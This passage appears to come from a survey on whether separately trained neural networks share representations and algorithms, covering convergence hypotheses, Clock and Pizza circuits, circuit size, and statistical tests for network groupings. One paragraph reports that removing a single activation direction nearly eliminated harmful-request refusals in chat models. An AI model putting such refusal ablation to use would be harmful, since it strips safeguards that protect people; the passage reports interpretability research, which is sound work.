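Shi and colleagues account for the conflicting results by ranking tests of similarity from strict to lenient. Suppose three inputs lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth in one network, and at 1, 10 and 100 in another. The order is the same in both networks, so the fourth input has the same nearest neighbors, but the distances differ. A test of distances is therefore stricter than a test of neighbors. Some tests can't be ranked against each other, since two networks can share a spanning tree without sharing neighbor sets, or the reverse. Mathematicians call such a partial ranking a lattice if any two members have a nearest common upper bound and a nearest common lower bound.

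According to the *Lattice Representation Hypothesis*, what two networks share is the set of tests they pass, and studies disagree because they use different tests. The Platonic hypothesis makes a claim about the strictest test, but its evidence comes from neighbor overlap, one of the more lenient tests. The *Lattice Representation Hypothesis* also states that training procedure, objective, sample size and model type each affect which tests separately trained networks reliably pass.

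Shi and colleagues used a linear autoencoder to show that the training procedure affects whether networks converge on one representation. This simple network compresses its input with one matrix, E, and reconstructs it with another, W. Replacing E by VE and W by WV⁻¹, for any invertible matrix V, leaves the output unchanged but can stretch the internal representation. With ordinary gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of networks had closely matching representations, whether measured by neighbors, distances or CKA, regardless of the number of training examples. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the representations matched reliably when networks were trained on 4,096 or more examples.

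More data therefore doesn't always remove differences between seeds, though a small change in the training method may. Results from image networks were less clear-cut. At 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs trained without weight decay agreed on neighbors, although Shi and colleagues had predicted they wouldn't reliably agree.

They also prove that, in an idealized model, networks with two different objectives converge to the same ordering of all distances but not to the same distances. Groups based on objective would then disappear when similarity is measured by neighbor overlap but persist when it is measured by CKA. Existing vision and language models differ by more than this, because after a linear adjustment, allowing for any order-preserving distortion of the distances explained almost none of the remaining mismatch.

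### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

*Umwelt* is a biologist's term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a system's representations depend on its constraints, which include its senses, goals, resources and environment. For an artificial network, these include its architecture, training data and objective. On this view, systems' representations become similar where their constraints overlap, and the remaining differences may be useful adaptations rather than errors that further training would remove.

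Their evidence comes from animals, people and networks. Mantis shrimp have sixteen types of photoreceptor, compared with three in humans. Some migratory birds detect the Earth's magnetic field, which many species cannot do. The human brain represents familiar faces differently from unfamiliar ones, and learning to read can produce a specialized brain region. Many image networks rely on texture to recognize objects, whereas people rely more on overall shape. Networks trained on different tasks also form different representations.

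These examples show that differences can be systematic, but most don't test what happens as general-purpose networks grow. The Platonic hypothesis already allows for systems with different information or narrow tasks, so the mantis shrimp is not a counterexample. Bosch and colleagues predict that a bee with more brain capacity and data would still not develop human representations.

They also cite differences between networks that started from different random weights. These differences can be consistent and measurable, but it is hard to see how they could be adaptations, since the networks share the same task, data and architecture.

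Bosch and colleagues allow that some representations may be universal. For example, vision, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because shared constraints could explain any similarity and different constraints could explain any difference. To test it, researchers would need to measure how much two systems' constraints overlap before comparing their representations. This is feasible for networks because people choose the architecture, data and objective.

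### From similar representations to one reality

Even complete convergence would not establish what the networks represent. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply to neural networks a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose an internal state responds to dogs but also, in poor light, to horses. It might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and always be right. If two networks shared this state and it responded to the same things in both, their representations would match perfectly, but that wouldn't settle which description is correct.

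Some philosophers hold that what a state represents depends on its function. In Nicholas Shea's version of this view, the function can come from learning as well as from biological evolution. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying how later parts of a network use a state to perform a task. They argue that existing similarity scores support only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

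Human choices, rather than a common reality, could also explain the similar structures. People take the photographs and write the captions, so both reflect human interests. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build human-like systems and favor designs that suit the available hardware.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but objects to the proposed endpoint. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events, and a distribution is not a representation that others could come to resemble. Their derivation does supply a possible endpoint, the table of similarities based on how often events occur together, but they prove convergence to it only for the idealized world and call it one candidate among several.

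These objections apply to claims about reality and content. They matter less for classification, because groups defined by structure would merge if their representations became the same, whatever those representations were about.

### Predictions about structural groups

The hypotheses make different predictions about groups of general-purpose models as the models grow.

| Hypothesis | What converges | What happens to structural groups |
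| --- | --- | --- |
| Platonic | The whole representation, including distances | They merge under every reasonable measure |
| Aristotelian | Which inputs are neighbors | They merge by neighbor overlap but may stay separate by distance |
| Lattice | Whatever the training procedure, objective, sample size and type of model allow | They may merge under lenient tests and stay separate under stricter ones |
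| Umwelt | What shared constraints favor | They persist where architecture, data or objective still differ |

You and colleagues would extend the Aristotelian prediction to groups based on spanning trees.

Two groups of networks can become more similar to each other without merging. Suppose the average overlap between the groups rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while the overlap within each rises from 0.6 to 0.8. All the networks have become more alike, but the groups are as distinct as before, because overlap within them still exceeds overlap between them by 0.3. The main studies track how similarity between vision and language models changes with ability or size, but don't report whether similarity within each type rises at the same rate.

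The best-supported claim is that networks roughly agree on which inputs are neighbors, though this depends on how researchers process the activations. At finer scales, vision and language models still differ greatly.

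## Groups defined by algorithm and circuit

Two networks can represent the same inputs as neighbors and still compute their answers differently. To group networks by how they compute, researchers look for the algorithm a network runs, or for its *circuit*, the set of components that carries out an identifiable part of the computation. Grouping networks this way comes closest to what people usually mean when they ask whether two networks work alike, but the answer can depend on how detailed the description is.

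Outputs alone may not reveal the algorithm. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems of noisy binary units. In one, the units feed back into each other, and in the other they form a one-way chain. At a particular delay after the input, both systems give every output with exactly the same probability, so no number of input–output trials at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single unit inside the system distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

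### Swapping activations between inputs

An *interchange intervention* tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. Recording the activations can only show that they contain the information. Researchers run the network on two inputs, called the base and the donor. They replace some of the activations from the base run with those from the donor run and let the network finish. If the replaced activations carry the relevant information, the output changes to match the donor.

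He and colleagues used this test on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and pass a vector of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The networks had to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Suppose the base starts with 101, the donor starts with 100, and both continue with 010. The base contains three 1s, so the normal answer is "odd". After the first three digits, the researchers copy some hidden units from the donor run into the base run. If those units carry the running count, the network continues as if it had read 100 and answers "even". The success rate of a set of units is the share of such tests in which the answer follows the donor.

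### Clock and Pizza

The best-known dispute about whether networks run the same algorithm concerns modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. For inputs a and b, the network scores each possible answer c and predicts the one with the highest score.

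The networks that Zhong and colleagues analyzed place the numbers on circles. Each number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number called the *frequency*. In the *Clock* algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, the network adds the angles of a and b with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The score for answer c is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c)),

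which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The identities require the network to multiply a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this, because it multiplies information from one token by a weight that can depend on another.

In the *Pizza* algorithm, the network averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)),

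so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center of the circle. The angle of this line is only half of what the network needs, and a negative factor puts the midpoint on the far side of the center. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| never differs from cos 2t by more than about 0.17. They are also easy to compute. With r as in the XOR network, |z| = r(z) + r(−z). The resulting score is approximately

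Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

(The trained networks used a more complicated version of this approximation.)

The extra factor makes the two algorithms' scores differ. With w = 2π/59, the Clock score for the correct answer is 1 for every pair of inputs. The Pizza score is about 0.999 when a − b = 1 but only 0.027 when a − b = 29, because the two points are then almost opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the center. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their midpoint exactly at the center, so the midpoint cannot distinguish them, although their sums are 8 and 10. A network can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. For example, doubling the frequency raises the factor for a difference of 29 from 0.027 to 0.999.

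Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers in detail. They gave Model B ordinary attention but held Model A's attention weights constant, which prevents attention from multiplying the inputs. When they kept only one of Model A's circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the model's scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Model A was right 33% of the time with one circle and 91% with three, while Model B was always right with three.

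The 75% for the wrong formula is not very surprising, because each formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial data generated by the other (*Grokking Can Be Steered*, 2026). The 81% comes from the extra factor, |cos|, which averages 2/π, while cos² averages ½, and (2/π)² divided by ½ is about 0.81. A good fit to one formula therefore doesn't rule out the other. A better test is to add the Pizza terms to a Clock description and see whether the fit improves. It improved by at most 0.0012 in the networks studied in that paper, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza data.

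To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues used two measures. *Distance irrelevance* is how much the correct answer's score typically varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by how much it varies among all pairs. It is 0 for a pure Pizza network, whose correct scores depend only on the difference. It was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B. *Gradient symmetricity* is high if making the same small change to the representation of a or of b affects the scores in the same way. Unlike multiplication, averaging generally has this symmetry because it treats the two inputs alike. Gradient symmetricity was 99% for Model A and 33% for Model B.

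Zhong and colleagues then trained networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the learned algorithm changed from Pizza to Clock, and in wider networks the change came at a higher share. The transition was clear but not perfectly sharp, and they suggest that some networks in between may use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. The cutoff between the two algorithms is also partly a matter of choice. They say Clock networks typically have a distance irrelevance above 0.4, but they set the cutoff at 0.6.

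The classification also leaves out most of Zhong and colleagues' networks. Among one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on held-out examples, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The rest arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

### One algorithm or two

Two papers from 2025 argue that networks classed as Clock and Pizza share an underlying algorithm, but their claims differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks' computation to the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder restricts the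 answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only 10 belongs to both sets.

The Chinese remainder theorem can't be used to split up addition modulo 59, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with *approximate cosets*, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle at a given frequency. Several candidate answers score high at each frequency, but only the correct one scores high at all of them. For example, at frequency 1 the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is too high by one scores 0.994. At frequency 17, the correct answer still scores 1, but the wrong one scores −0.237. Adding the scores from both frequencies increases the correct answer's lead from 0.006 to about 1.24.

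They prove that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough for a reasonable lead. In their trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically. The study covers transformers with constant and ordinary attention, as well as simpler networks without attention, all with one to four layers. The input to nearly every first-layer neuron was close to

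cos(2πfa/n + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/n + φ₂),

where n is the modulus, f is the neuron's frequency and φ₁ and φ₂ are shifts. Across many training settings, replacing neurons with fitted formulas left the networks' accuracy at 100%, though later layers of transformers also needed terms in a + b.

This account is compatible with the existence of two circuits. McCracken and colleagues call their algorithm a template that the very different Clock and Pizza circuits can both implement. They compare it to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the data in a queue or a linked list.

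Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the two circuits are not distinct either. They studied the combined inputs to all first-layer neurons that share a frequency. They prove that under certain assumptions, as a and b vary, these inputs form either a disc made of sums of points on the circle, as in Pizza, if the shifts φ₁ and φ₂ are equal, or a torus (the surface of a ring) if the shifts are independent. Under these assumptions, the inputs cannot form the single circle that Clock would produce at this stage.

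They trained 703 networks of each architecture. Those with constant attention and those with ordinary attention had very similar shifts, usually close to equal, which corresponds to the disc. The example Clock network that Zhong and colleagues published also formed a disc. Networks that received a and b side by side, without attention, formed a torus.

Transformers with constant and ordinary attention still differ in some ways. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity, the values for the two types overlapped, so neither measure always separates them. But their table lists the difference in gradient symmetricity as very strong. The results are more consistent with a continuum, on which architecture shifts the average, than with two separate classes or no difference.

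Their broadest claim is that networks learn one universal shape or linear projections of it. For some networks this is true almost by construction, because two numbers on separate circles define a point on a torus, and a layer that only adds weighted coordinates must produce linear projections of that torus.

Much of the disagreement comes from the level of description.

| Level | What researchers compare | Clock and Pizza |
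| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall strategy | Whether several frequencies together single out the answer | The same |
| First layer | The shape formed by the neurons' inputs | The same shape in most transformers of either sort |
| Scores | Whether the correct score depends on a − b | Different formulas, but overlapping values in trained networks |
| Operations | Multiplication or absolute values | Different |

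The most useful level of description depends on what a person wants to predict. Knowing the strategy is enough to predict roughly how many frequencies a network needs for a larger modulus. Predicting which sums fail after someone removes all but one circle requires more detail. In that test, Model A's accuracy dropped to zero for some differences between a and b, while Model B's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. Later papers have not settled on one level. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), on modular multiplication, cites Clock and Pizza as evidence that one task has several solutions, and also cites the unified account.

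Networks on the same side of the boundary can still differ in their outputs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* varied the learning rule, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 for every seed and rule, well within the Clock range. Yet the full tables of scores from two seeds of the standard rule had a correlation of only 0.446. Correlations between different rules were about the same, so these tables don't support grouping the networks by learning rule.

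### Fixed points in recurrent networks

How alike recurrent networks look also depends on the level of description. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) compares the geometry of these networks' activations with the arrangement of their *fixed points*, the hidden states that an update leaves unchanged.

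A network with one hidden unit shows why fixed points matter. Suppose each update replaces the state h with tanh(2h), a smooth S-shaped function between −1 and 1. The fixed points, where the update leaves h unchanged, are 0 and about ±0.96. From 0.1, the state moves to 0.20, 0.38 and 0.64 and then approaches 0.96. From −0.1, it approaches −0.96. The two outer points are stable and can store one bit. The point at 0 is unstable and marks the boundary between them.

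Maheswaranathan and colleagues used three tasks from neuroscience. In the first, networks had to remember the last nonzero value, +1 or −1, on each of three input channels. In the second, they produced a sine wave at a frequency set by the input. In the third, they added up one of two noisy signals, chosen by another input. The researchers combined four recurrent architectures with two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They used 30 seeds for each of these 96 combinations, which gave 2,880 networks per task.

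The networks clustered by architecture and activation function under SVCCA, and CKA gave similar results. Trained and untrained networks of the same architecture could score as more similar than trained networks of different architectures. A high score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that two recurrent networks solve a task in the same way.

The fixed points varied much less. In the memory task, a typical network had eight stable points, one for each combination of three remembered values, and unstable points between them. To turn this arrangement into a graph, the researchers started the network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded how often it ended up at each of the others. All the architectures produced very similar graphs. In the sine-wave task, the networks had one fixed point in the middle of each oscillation, with small but systematic differences in the frequency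 of the motion around it.

The agreement on the memory task is partly due to the task itself, because storing eight combinations in stable states requires at least eight such states. The arrangement of the unstable points is better evidence of a common solution. To simplify matching the graphs, Maheswaranathan and colleagues also excluded networks that didn't have the most common number of fixed points from the comparison. These made up less than 10% of the total, but any rare alternative solution would probably be among them.

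### The number of components in a circuit

Researchers can use interchange interventions to compare circuits simply by counting the components that carry the relevant information. He et al. define *circuit size* as the number of components in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold. They calculated it for 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units and perfect accuracy on the odd-or-even task. With a threshold of 0.9, the circuit size was two in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

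They also studied six language models with the GPT-2 small architecture. One was OpenAI's original, and the other five were trained identically except for the random seed. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. Attention heads are the parallel units that move information between tokens. For each of 2,048 pairs of prompts, the researchers copied the outputs of selected heads from one prompt to the other, testing all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads.

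At a threshold of 0.9, GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the other five models needed two. All six were at least 98.9% accurate, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The seed may not explain it either, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately, with a different recipe. The other five models differ only in seed, and at a threshold of 0.95 some of them needed two heads and others three.

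This sensitivity makes circuit size a poor basis for kinds. Suppose the best pair of heads succeeds 91% of the time in one model and 89% in another, while the best set of three succeeds 96% of the time in both. At a threshold of 0.9, the first model has a circuit size of 2 and the second a size of 3, although the two are nearly the same. A threshold of 0.88 or 0.95 would put them together. Training can also change a network's circuit size without affecting its accuracy. In one of the language models, circuit size at a threshold of 0.95 went from 2 to 3 and back to 2 during the second half of training.

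Measurement error also makes it hard to tell whether a circuit near the threshold meets it. Researchers usually estimate a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and compare the estimate with the threshold. A study by He and colleagues tested this practice on claims that were false by half a percentage point. The practice accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The study proposes a test that limits the rate of false claims to a chosen level, such as 5%. The number of interventions this test needs grows with the inverse square of the distance from the threshold, so halving the distance requires about four times as many.

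In further tests on seven chat models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, recalling a country's capital took exactly two heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and exactly three in both the 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions from the same family. The number of heads therefore doesn't simply rise or fall with model size. It also doesn't show what the heads do, so two circuits of the same size may work differently. Listing the best success rate for one head, two heads, three heads and so on would preserve more information than a single count.

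Some claims about mechanism are less sensitive to the threshold. In the five chat models that refused most harmful requests, He and colleagues found a direction in activation space whose removal cut refusals from between 65% and 91% of the requests to at most 1.4%. The claim under test required only that refusals fall below 10%, so a moderate change in that limit would not alter the result. The models refuse at different rates, but in all of them refusal depends on one direction, possibly because their developers used similar training methods.

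### Two ways to sort numbers

A difference in circuits is more useful for classification if it predicts something else about the networks. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained two-layer transformers to read a list of distinct whole numbers and write them in increasing order. Most training lists had 16 numbers. The networks saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights.

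The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each trained network. Some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others dropped to about zero. Almost no networks fell in between. Gatmiry and colleagues call the two groups *single-stage* and *two-stage* solutions. On lists longer than those in training, the two-stage networks remained almost perfect, but the single-stage networks failed.

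The reason seems to be the gaps between successive numbers. A list of 32 numbers from 1 to 512 has an average gap of about 16. With 256 numbers the average gap is about 2, and with all 512 every gap is 1. Single-stage networks cannot sort runs of consecutive numbers even in short lists. Such runs are rare in random lists of the training length, so the networks' measured accuracy on those lists was still perfect.

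In two-stage networks, the first attention layer mainly handles small gaps and the second handles large ones. At average gaps, the layers also seem to work together. When the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a chosen number, the second layer usually attended most to a number between the current one and the chosen one. The first layer seems to supply an upper limit that narrows the second layer's search. At average gaps, the second layer attended most to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first.

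This grouping comes closer to a kind than grouping by circuit size does. Like the BERT clusters separated by loss barriers, it predicts failures that architecture and training data could not, because all the networks shared the same architecture and data. The groups also reappear across many seeds, and the removal test separates them without a finely tuned threshold. Gatmiry and colleagues could steer networks toward either solution by changing the relative scale of the initial weights in different layers, so the share of networks in each group depends on the training setup.

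Knowing only that a network is "two-stage" isn't enough to predict whether it will handle longer inputs, because the link between solution type and generalization changes with the task. When networks were trained to find the smallest number in a list, some again used one attention layer and others used two, but this time the single-stage solutions did better on longer lists. When networks were trained to break an amount into coins, they were more spread out, and solution type predicted generalization less well.

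Without the second attention layer, most of the two-stage sorting networks could still find the next number when it was only 1 higher, but a minority could not. A finer classification would therefore split the two-stage group, but it is unclear whether the split would predict anything further.

### An organization that recurs across seeds

Networks with different circuits can still share a coarser organization. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked for such an organization in a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. They compared four versions of the model that had different initial weights and orders of training data.

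The study uses *susceptibilities*, which measure how a head's weights relate to the prediction of a particular token in context. Roughly, the researchers consider small random changes to the model's weights and check whether changes to one head that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on that token by more than average. If so, the head probably helps to predict the token, and the susceptibility is negative. If the same changes tend to make the token more likely, the head probably works against predicting it, and the susceptibility is positive. The model has 16 heads, so each token in context gets a list of 16 numbers.

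Wang and colleagues used UMAP to plot these lists as points, so that tokens with similar lists are usually close together. The points form a long, thin shape that the researchers compare to a serpent. Tokens that most heads help to predict lie at one end, and tokens that most heads work against lie at the other. Word endings, numbers, brackets and repeated phrases occupy different regions. A group of spaces and line breaks sticks out from the main body, and the researchers link this "spacing fin" to a previously unknown mechanism for counting spaces.

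The regions appeared in similar places for all four seeds and developed in a similar order during training. Earlier work by some of the same researchers also used susceptibilities to identify the heads that continue repeated phrases in each of the four models. These results are evidence that how heads specialize doesn't depend entirely on the seed.

This evidence is a limited basis for classification. Wang and colleagues judged the similarity of the maps mainly by eye, using token categories they had defined beforehand. UMAP can also distort large distances and hide differences in density, though the researchers checked that the main features reflected points close together in the original 16 dimensions. All four models had the same architecture and learned from the same sort of text, so the layout their maps share may come from the data. If so, models with different circuits could produce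 the same map, so it could not be used to tell them apart.

### When two interpretations are equivalent

Comparing two networks' algorithms usually requires working out each algorithm first. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to compare them without doing so. Sun and Toneva define an *interpretation* as a description of the algorithm at a chosen level of detail, and an *implementation* as any network that fits the description. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

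Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from a sample:

1. Find the components of each network that don't belong to the circuit for the task.
2. Change or remove some of these components to make variants of each network. Since the circuit is intact, the variants should have the same interpretation as the original.
3. Compare a variant of the first network with another variant of the same network and with a variant of the second network. Record whether its representations are at least as close to those of its own relative. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one network's representations into the other's.
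4. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat the whole procedure n times.

If s is the number of times, out of 2n comparisons, that a variant was closer to its own relative, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks have the same interpretation, a variant should be closer to its own relative only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variant is always closer to its own relative, the score is 0. With n = 10 and s = 14, the score is 0.6.

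Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks with known algorithms. The networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva built transformers by hand for six interpretations, four based on sorting the list and two on counting duplicates, and made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same interpretation had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting interpretations and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score reflected broad similarities as well as exact matches.

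Sun and Toneva then applied the method to the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit for this task, while models in the Pythia family share another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The earlier work on Pythia also found that larger models need more components for the same interpretation, which is another reason not to classify networks by circuit size. Two pairs from different families, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva have no firm explanation.

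The result for these language models is weaker evidence than the result for the hand-built networks. GPT-2 and Pythia models differ in training data and other design choices, which could affect linear similarity even if the algorithms were the same. The recurrent networks that clustered by architecture despite having similar fixed points show that this can happen. Sun and Toneva prove that representational similarity can characterize equivalence under certain conditions, but researchers still have to show that a given pair of models meets them.

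Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. In another experiment, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's circuit for naming parts of speech with its ordinary next-word prediction. Congruity was 0.48 for tokens in general, and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. The difference supports their guess that these predictions rely more on grammar. But 0.48 is slightly higher than the average between different sorting algorithms, and part of that score may come from comparing two tasks within the same model.

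Researchers using the method don't have to describe the algorithm, but they still have to find the circuit. If they leave out an important component, changing that component may produce variants that no longer run the original algorithm. Sun and Toneva also cite work showing that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits, so even a correct circuit doesn't determine a unique interpretation.

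The formal condition does not settle the dispute over modular addition either, because the result depends on the level of detail chosen for the interpretations. If they include the formula for the scores, a network that follows the Pizza formula exactly does not implement Clock, and the two interpretations are not equivalent. But Clock and Pizza networks both implement a less detailed interpretation that only requires several frequencies to single out the correct answer.

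## Testing whether a grouping is real

A clustering algorithm will turn any table of distances between networks into groups, whether the distances are computed from weights, loss barriers, activations or circuits. Hierarchical clustering, for example, returns a tree even when the networks are evenly spread.

Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, drew 100 random points from a single bell-shaped cloud, split them into three clusters using hierarchical clustering, and tested whether two of the clusters had different averages. Across 2,000 such clouds, a standard test found "significant" differences far more often than it should have. The algorithm puts nearby points together, so the clusters' averages differ even when the data contain no groups. As *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) explains, the standard test is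 meant for groups fixed before anyone sees the data.

### Three scores for clusters

A network's *silhouette* compares its distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the network's average distance from the rest of its own group and b is its average distance from the members of the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the network fits its group well, and a score near 0 means that it lies on the boundary. If the score is negative, the network is closer to the other group.

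In an invented example with three networks of each of two types, networks of the same type are 0.2 apart and networks of different types are 0.6 apart. Each network's silhouette is then (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6, or 0.67. By a common rule of thumb, an average silhouette above 0.5 indicates reasonable clusters, and one above 0.7 indicates strong clusters.

Suppose six networks lie at equal intervals along a line, and we cut the line in the middle. From each end inward, the silhouettes are 0.63, 0.67 and 0.25, and they average 0.51. That average counts as reasonable clustering, although the networks have no groups. Silhouettes are useful for comparing different ways to cut the same data and for finding borderline members, such as the two middle networks here. But they are undefined for fewer than two groups, so they can never support the conclusion that there is only one.

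The *cophenetic correlation* measures how well a tree summarizes the distances between networks. It is the correlation, across all pairs of networks, between their original distance and the height at which the tree joins them. If A and B are 0.50 apart and C is 0.51 from both, the tree joins A and B at 0.50 and adds C at 0.51. The correlation is then 1, even though the three networks are almost equally far apart. This is another reason not to read much into the high correlation for the fused typology of vision models.

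The *gap statistic*, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001) introduced in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, compares the clusters with those in data that have no groups. It uses the within-cluster dispersion W, the sum of squared distances between the points and the centers of their clusters. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) note that W tends to fall whenever the number of clusters rises. For the six evenly spaced networks, it falls from 17.5 with one cluster to 4 with two. For k clusters, the gap is

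Gap(k) = average of ln W(k) in reference data − ln W(k) in the real data.

The reference data are usually random points spread evenly over the same range. A large gap means the clusters in the real data are tighter than those the algorithm finds in structureless data. The result can also be a single cluster.

The result still depends on the reference. A public collection may contain 30 ResNets and only a few intermediate designs because ResNets are popular. The ResNets would form a tight cluster and produce a large gap, even if networks in general varied smoothly from one design to the next.

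### The smallest possible p-value

If researchers fix the groups in advance, they can use a *permutation test*. Suppose the two types in the invented example are two training objectives. The average distance between types exceeds the average distance within types by 0.4. The researchers compute the same difference for every way of dividing the six networks into two groups of three. The p-value is the share of divisions for which the difference is at least 0.4.

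There are only ten such divisions, and the real one always counts toward the p-value, so the p-value cannot be below 0.10 however distinct the types are. With four networks of each type, there are 35 divisions and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03. With five of each, there are 126 divisions and the minimum is about 0.008. Using more test images makes the distances more precise but doesn't lower these limits, which depend only on the number of networks.

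A permutation test can't show that groups are real if they came from clustering the same distances. The clustering algorithm picks groups that are well separated, so the p-value will be at or near its minimum for almost any data. Gao and colleagues instead compare the result only with datasets on which the algorithm would have returned the same clusters. In one of their examples, the centers of two clusters are 4 units apart, and the algorithm would have returned the same clusters at any distance of at least 2.8, so the corrected test compares 4 only with distances in that range. The test assumes that the observations are independent, which is often false for networks.

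### Why relatives count for less

Suppose the three networks of one type are fine-tuned copies of a base model P, and the other three are fine-tuned copies of a base model Q. Then there are only two independent observations, one of each type, so no test can give a significant result. Any accidental difference between P and Q would separate the types.

Biologists have the same problem with species. *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) describes a hypothetical case of 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. An ordinary regression finds a significant relationship between two traits, although there is none within either group. The 40 species amount to about three independent data points. Choosing species at random from the two groups doesn't help, and rank-based tests are hardly better.

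Felsenstein's solution is to analyze differences between relatives, which he calls contrasts:

1. Find two species in the tree that are each other's closest relatives, and subtract one's trait value from the other's. The difference reflects only what happened after their lineages split.
2. Divide the difference by √(v₁ + v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the lengths of the two branches, measured as the expected variance of the change along them.
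3. Replace the two species with an estimate of their ancestor, an average that gives more weight to the species with the shorter branch. Lengthen the ancestor's own branch by v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂) to allow for the error in the estimate.
4. Repeat until one species is left. A tree of n species gives n − 1 independent contrasts.

As an example with networks, suppose a weight statistic is 1 and 2 in two fine-tuned copies of P, whose error rates are 11% and 10%. In two copies of Q, it is 5 and 6, and the error rates are 15% and 14%. Across all four networks, the statistic and the error rate have a correlation of 0.88. But within each pair, the network with the higher statistic has the lower error rate. Of the three contrasts, only the one between the P and Q families supports the positive relationship.

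Applying this method to trained networks would require a complete lineage record with branch lengths. Researchers could measure branch length by training steps or by how far the weights moved, but neither necessarily matches how much a trait is expected to change. The method would not work for merged and distilled networks because it requires a tree-shaped lineage.

Felsenstein's method also assumes that traits drift at random and independently along each branch. Fine-tuning is deliberate, and many developers push different base models toward the same assistant behavior. Felsenstein raises a similar concern about species under the same selection pressures.

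Base models trained from scratch have no common ancestor, so there are no branches to measure for a contrast like the one between P and Q. Linguists have a related problem when they compare language families, because a tree based on words of common origin covers only one family (*Computational Typology*, 2025).

Felsenstein also warns against inferring the tree from the traits under study. Researchers would do this if they reconstructed a lineage from weights and then used it to correct a grouping based on weights. With networks, however, researchers can often measure the parent's value instead of estimating it, and then subtract it from the child's.

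### Simpler remedies

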